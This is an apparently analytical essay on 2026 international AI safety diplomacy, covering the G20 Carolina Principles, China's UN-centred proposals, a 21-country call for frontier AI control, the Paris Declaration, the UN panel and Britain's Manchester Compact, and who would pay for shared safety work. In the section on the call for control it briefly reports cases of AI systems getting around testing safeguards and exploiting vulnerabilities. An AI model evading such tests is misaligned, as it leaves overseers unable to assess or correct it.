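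President Trump has described AI as a contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and answer that the United States might lose such a race, that racing could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the systems it builds. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety both by itself and with others. If the United States improved safety by itself, it would be acting like the largest member of a privileged group.

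The United States used its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to promote growth at a ministerial meeting in September 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes, including pro-innovation policy, intellectual property and supply chains, but safety is not among them. Ministers also agreed on the "Carolina Principles", which call on countries to invest in foundational research. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes the agreement as overcoming political differences. Agreement was probably easier because each country can decide how much to invest and in what.

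At that meeting, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, backed the UN as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also called for sharing AI research and technical experience while protecting intellectual property, and presented open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between countries.

China's most specific institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it announced in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. The announcement stressed development and cooperation but did not set out what members would have to pay. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributions from foreign academics, presents the proposal as part of China's contribution to global governance. The report itself calls for a system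 centred on the UN. It argues that rules in one country or region can't effectively constrain a technology that crosses borders, and that export controls make states less able and less willing to cooperate.

These arguments are reasonable, but they also suit China's interests. A UN system would give influence to the many developing countries that want access to AI and put pressure on the United States to relax its export controls. The American position suits American interests just as well. Neither government has offered to pay a fixed share of a common safety budget.

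### The call for control

Other governments want binding rules sooner. On 21 September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal initiated by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

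Finland and Norway have a clear reason to want an international body. An accident in an American or Chinese laboratory could harm them, and their regulators have no authority over either. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China are not among them. The 21 countries could still fund research and shared tests together, but they could not make the leading American developers submit their unreleased models, except through the EU's control of its own market.

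Seven weeks later, the Paris Declaration took up some of the same ideas. Besides the public repository of findings, the text published by Government.nl commits signatories to work on rapid alerts for serious incidents. They also agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it should cover. The phrase is a cautious description of a possible institution, which the declaration does not fund.

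### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. In July the panel presented its first assessment at the dialogue in Geneva, which 170 countries attended.

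The panel's assessment is close to a pure public good and can reduce duplicated reading, but the panel does not run experiments or test unreleased models. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, note that scientists and diplomats still work on separate tracks. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal route for the panel's evidence into the next dialogue in May 2027, and a common safety baseline built from existing standards.

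They also ask for a trust fund, like the one that supports the IPCC, to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money take part. This is one of the few clear requests for pooled money in the current diplomacy, but the money would pay for people to attend meetings. The IPCC's fund depends on voluntary contributions, and the IPCC doesn't pay the scientists who write its reports. An AI panel can probably recruit authors in the same way, but volunteers can't supply a thousand chips or a secure laboratory.

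A UN special summit on AI safety followed in Barbados on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the summit mainly stressed human-centred development and sharing the benefits more evenly. This emphasis makes sense because countries without frontier developers have little to offer a safety fund but much to gain from access. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries with a similar demand agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals in return for support from the protocol's fund.

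Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, see two opposite dangers. Rival systems led by the G7 and China could split technical standards, or the new mechanisms could have little substance. Diplomats can reduce the first danger by bringing everyone into one forum, but they often do so by asking less of the members, which increases the second.

### Britain's G20 presidency

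Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, is starting with international rules rather than local ones. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A British law alone would cover a much smaller market than the EU's and might lead companies to launch elsewhere first. But an international agreement may take a long time, and a government that waits for one has fewer domestic rules to show other countries.

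Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposed agreement is called the Manchester Compact. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists its main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London international affairs think tank Chatham House, supports using the presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI, and says Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. In March, Chatham House (2026) published a separate paper on how a crisis might break the deadlock. It recommends preparing diplomatic back-channels, networks of experts and better ways for companies to share information with governments, since companies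 hold most of the data on AI failures. Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for the idea that a crisis can break a deadlock. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on helping them respond.

The current proposals differ in what they would add to shared safety resources:

| Proposal | What it asks for | What it could add |
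|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles | National investment in foundational research | Safety research, if governments choose to fund it |
| China's position | UN-led standards and shared research | Common standards and published findings |
| Call by 21 countries | Mandatory tests and possibly an oversight body | More tests, which others can use if the results are shared |
| Paris Declaration | A public repository and incident alerts | Tools and findings, but no new money |
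| UN dialogue co-leads | A safety baseline and a trust fund | Money for taking part in meetings |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, incident reports and independent checks | Information about failures |

Most of these would require or encourage developers to produce information, which is useful and costs governments little. Far less of the diplomacy concerns what states should pay, or which states should provide chips and secure facilities.

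The G20 has no permanent secretariat or budget of its own, but in 2022 its members set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, with initial pledges of about $1.4 billion. Britain could propose a similar fund to run the Paris repository and pay for testing in countries that have no institute. But contributions to the Pandemic Fund are voluntary, and if the new fund worked the same way, each government could wait for the others to pay. Fixed shares would deal with that, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block them.
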